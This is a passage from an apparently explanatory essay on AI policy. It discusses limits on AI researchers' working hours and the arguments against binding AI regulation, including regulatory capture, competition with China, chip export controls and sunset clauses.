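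The guidance made it clear that 996 was illegal, but average hours stayed above the legal limit. China's National Bureau of Statistics put the average week of company employees at about 49 hours in 2023. The figure covers all types of companies, so we can't tell from it how technology firms responded. But with an average that high, many people must work well over the limit. A penalty of $1,200 is unlikely to deter a large employer.

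American federal law sets no general limit on adults' working hours and exempts many salaried professionals from overtime pay. The Deep View's *Inside OpenAI's case for an AI New Deal* (2026) describes an April policy paper in which OpenAI suggested trials of a 32-hour, four-day week. OpenAI's Adrien Ecoffet said the paper's ideas were "not fully baked". A legal maximum of 60 hours a week, with compulsory time records and no exemption for highly paid staff, would be a much smaller change for most employers than a 32-hour week, but it would still affect the people in the 80-hour teams.

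A limit on researchers' hours would probably slow frontier development a little at first. The effect would shrink as AI systems, which can work all night, do more of the research, so limiting hours is a poor way to control the speed of AI. It would remain just as good a way to protect the researchers.

### The case against binding limits

Critics say large companies want regulation because it will keep out smaller ones. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear-mongering to pursue regulatory capture. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video startup, argues that rules only companies with many lawyers can satisfy would let incumbents keep out new competitors. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg makes a related argument for giving many people access to powerful AI, as a safeguard against control by a few companies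 and governments.

Amodei answers that the rules would cover only frontier companies, which would remain liable for harm even if they complied. The economist Alex Tabarrok adds that regulatory capture usually happens slowly and in private, whereas people are debating AI rules in public. A waiting period also restricts the leader first, because a company that is catching up has no frontier model to hold back. But the rules could protect the leaders if a challenger had to pay for the same audits as soon as it caught up. Public funding for those audits would reduce this advantage.

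Amodei would give regulators the power to stop a model, and Le Pogam also worries that they could misuse it to punish a company they disliked or to favour another. A law could reduce the danger by requiring regulators to publish their reasons and letting companies appeal to a court. Neither would prevent every abuse, and long appeals could slow regulators down in an emergency.

The Trump administration mainly objects that strict rules would slow American progress and let China catch up. It does support some safeguards, and in September the White House negotiated a voluntary accord that encourages outside checks. Amodei replies that the United States can exercise some caution if it stops China from buying chips, renting American data centres remotely or copying American models. If the United States led by nine months and China matched the pace America kept before slowing down, China would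 take three years to catch up under rules that slowed American progress by a quarter, but only nine months if American progress stopped completely. The objection is therefore much stronger against a long pause than against a moderate slowdown.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used in AI, said in 2025 that export controls had failed and had encouraged Chinese companies to develop their own chips. Nvidia would lose sales under tighter controls, so it has a financial interest in opposing them, but Huang could be right about the long term. A country that makes its own chips is harder to restrict, and its chips are harder for foreign inspectors to count.

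Nvidia has also opposed putting kill switches or back doors in its chips, because hackers might find them. This is a serious objection to any agreement that depends on switching chips off remotely, but a much weaker one to counting chips and inspecting data centres, which need no hidden controls in the hardware.

Binding limits would also postpone some of AI's benefits, even if people went on using existing models. Lawmakers could shorten that delay by making the limits expire unless Congress renewed them. Supporters would then have to show that the extra time was making AI safer. But a company that disliked the rules would have a reason to do as little as possible and wait for them to expire.
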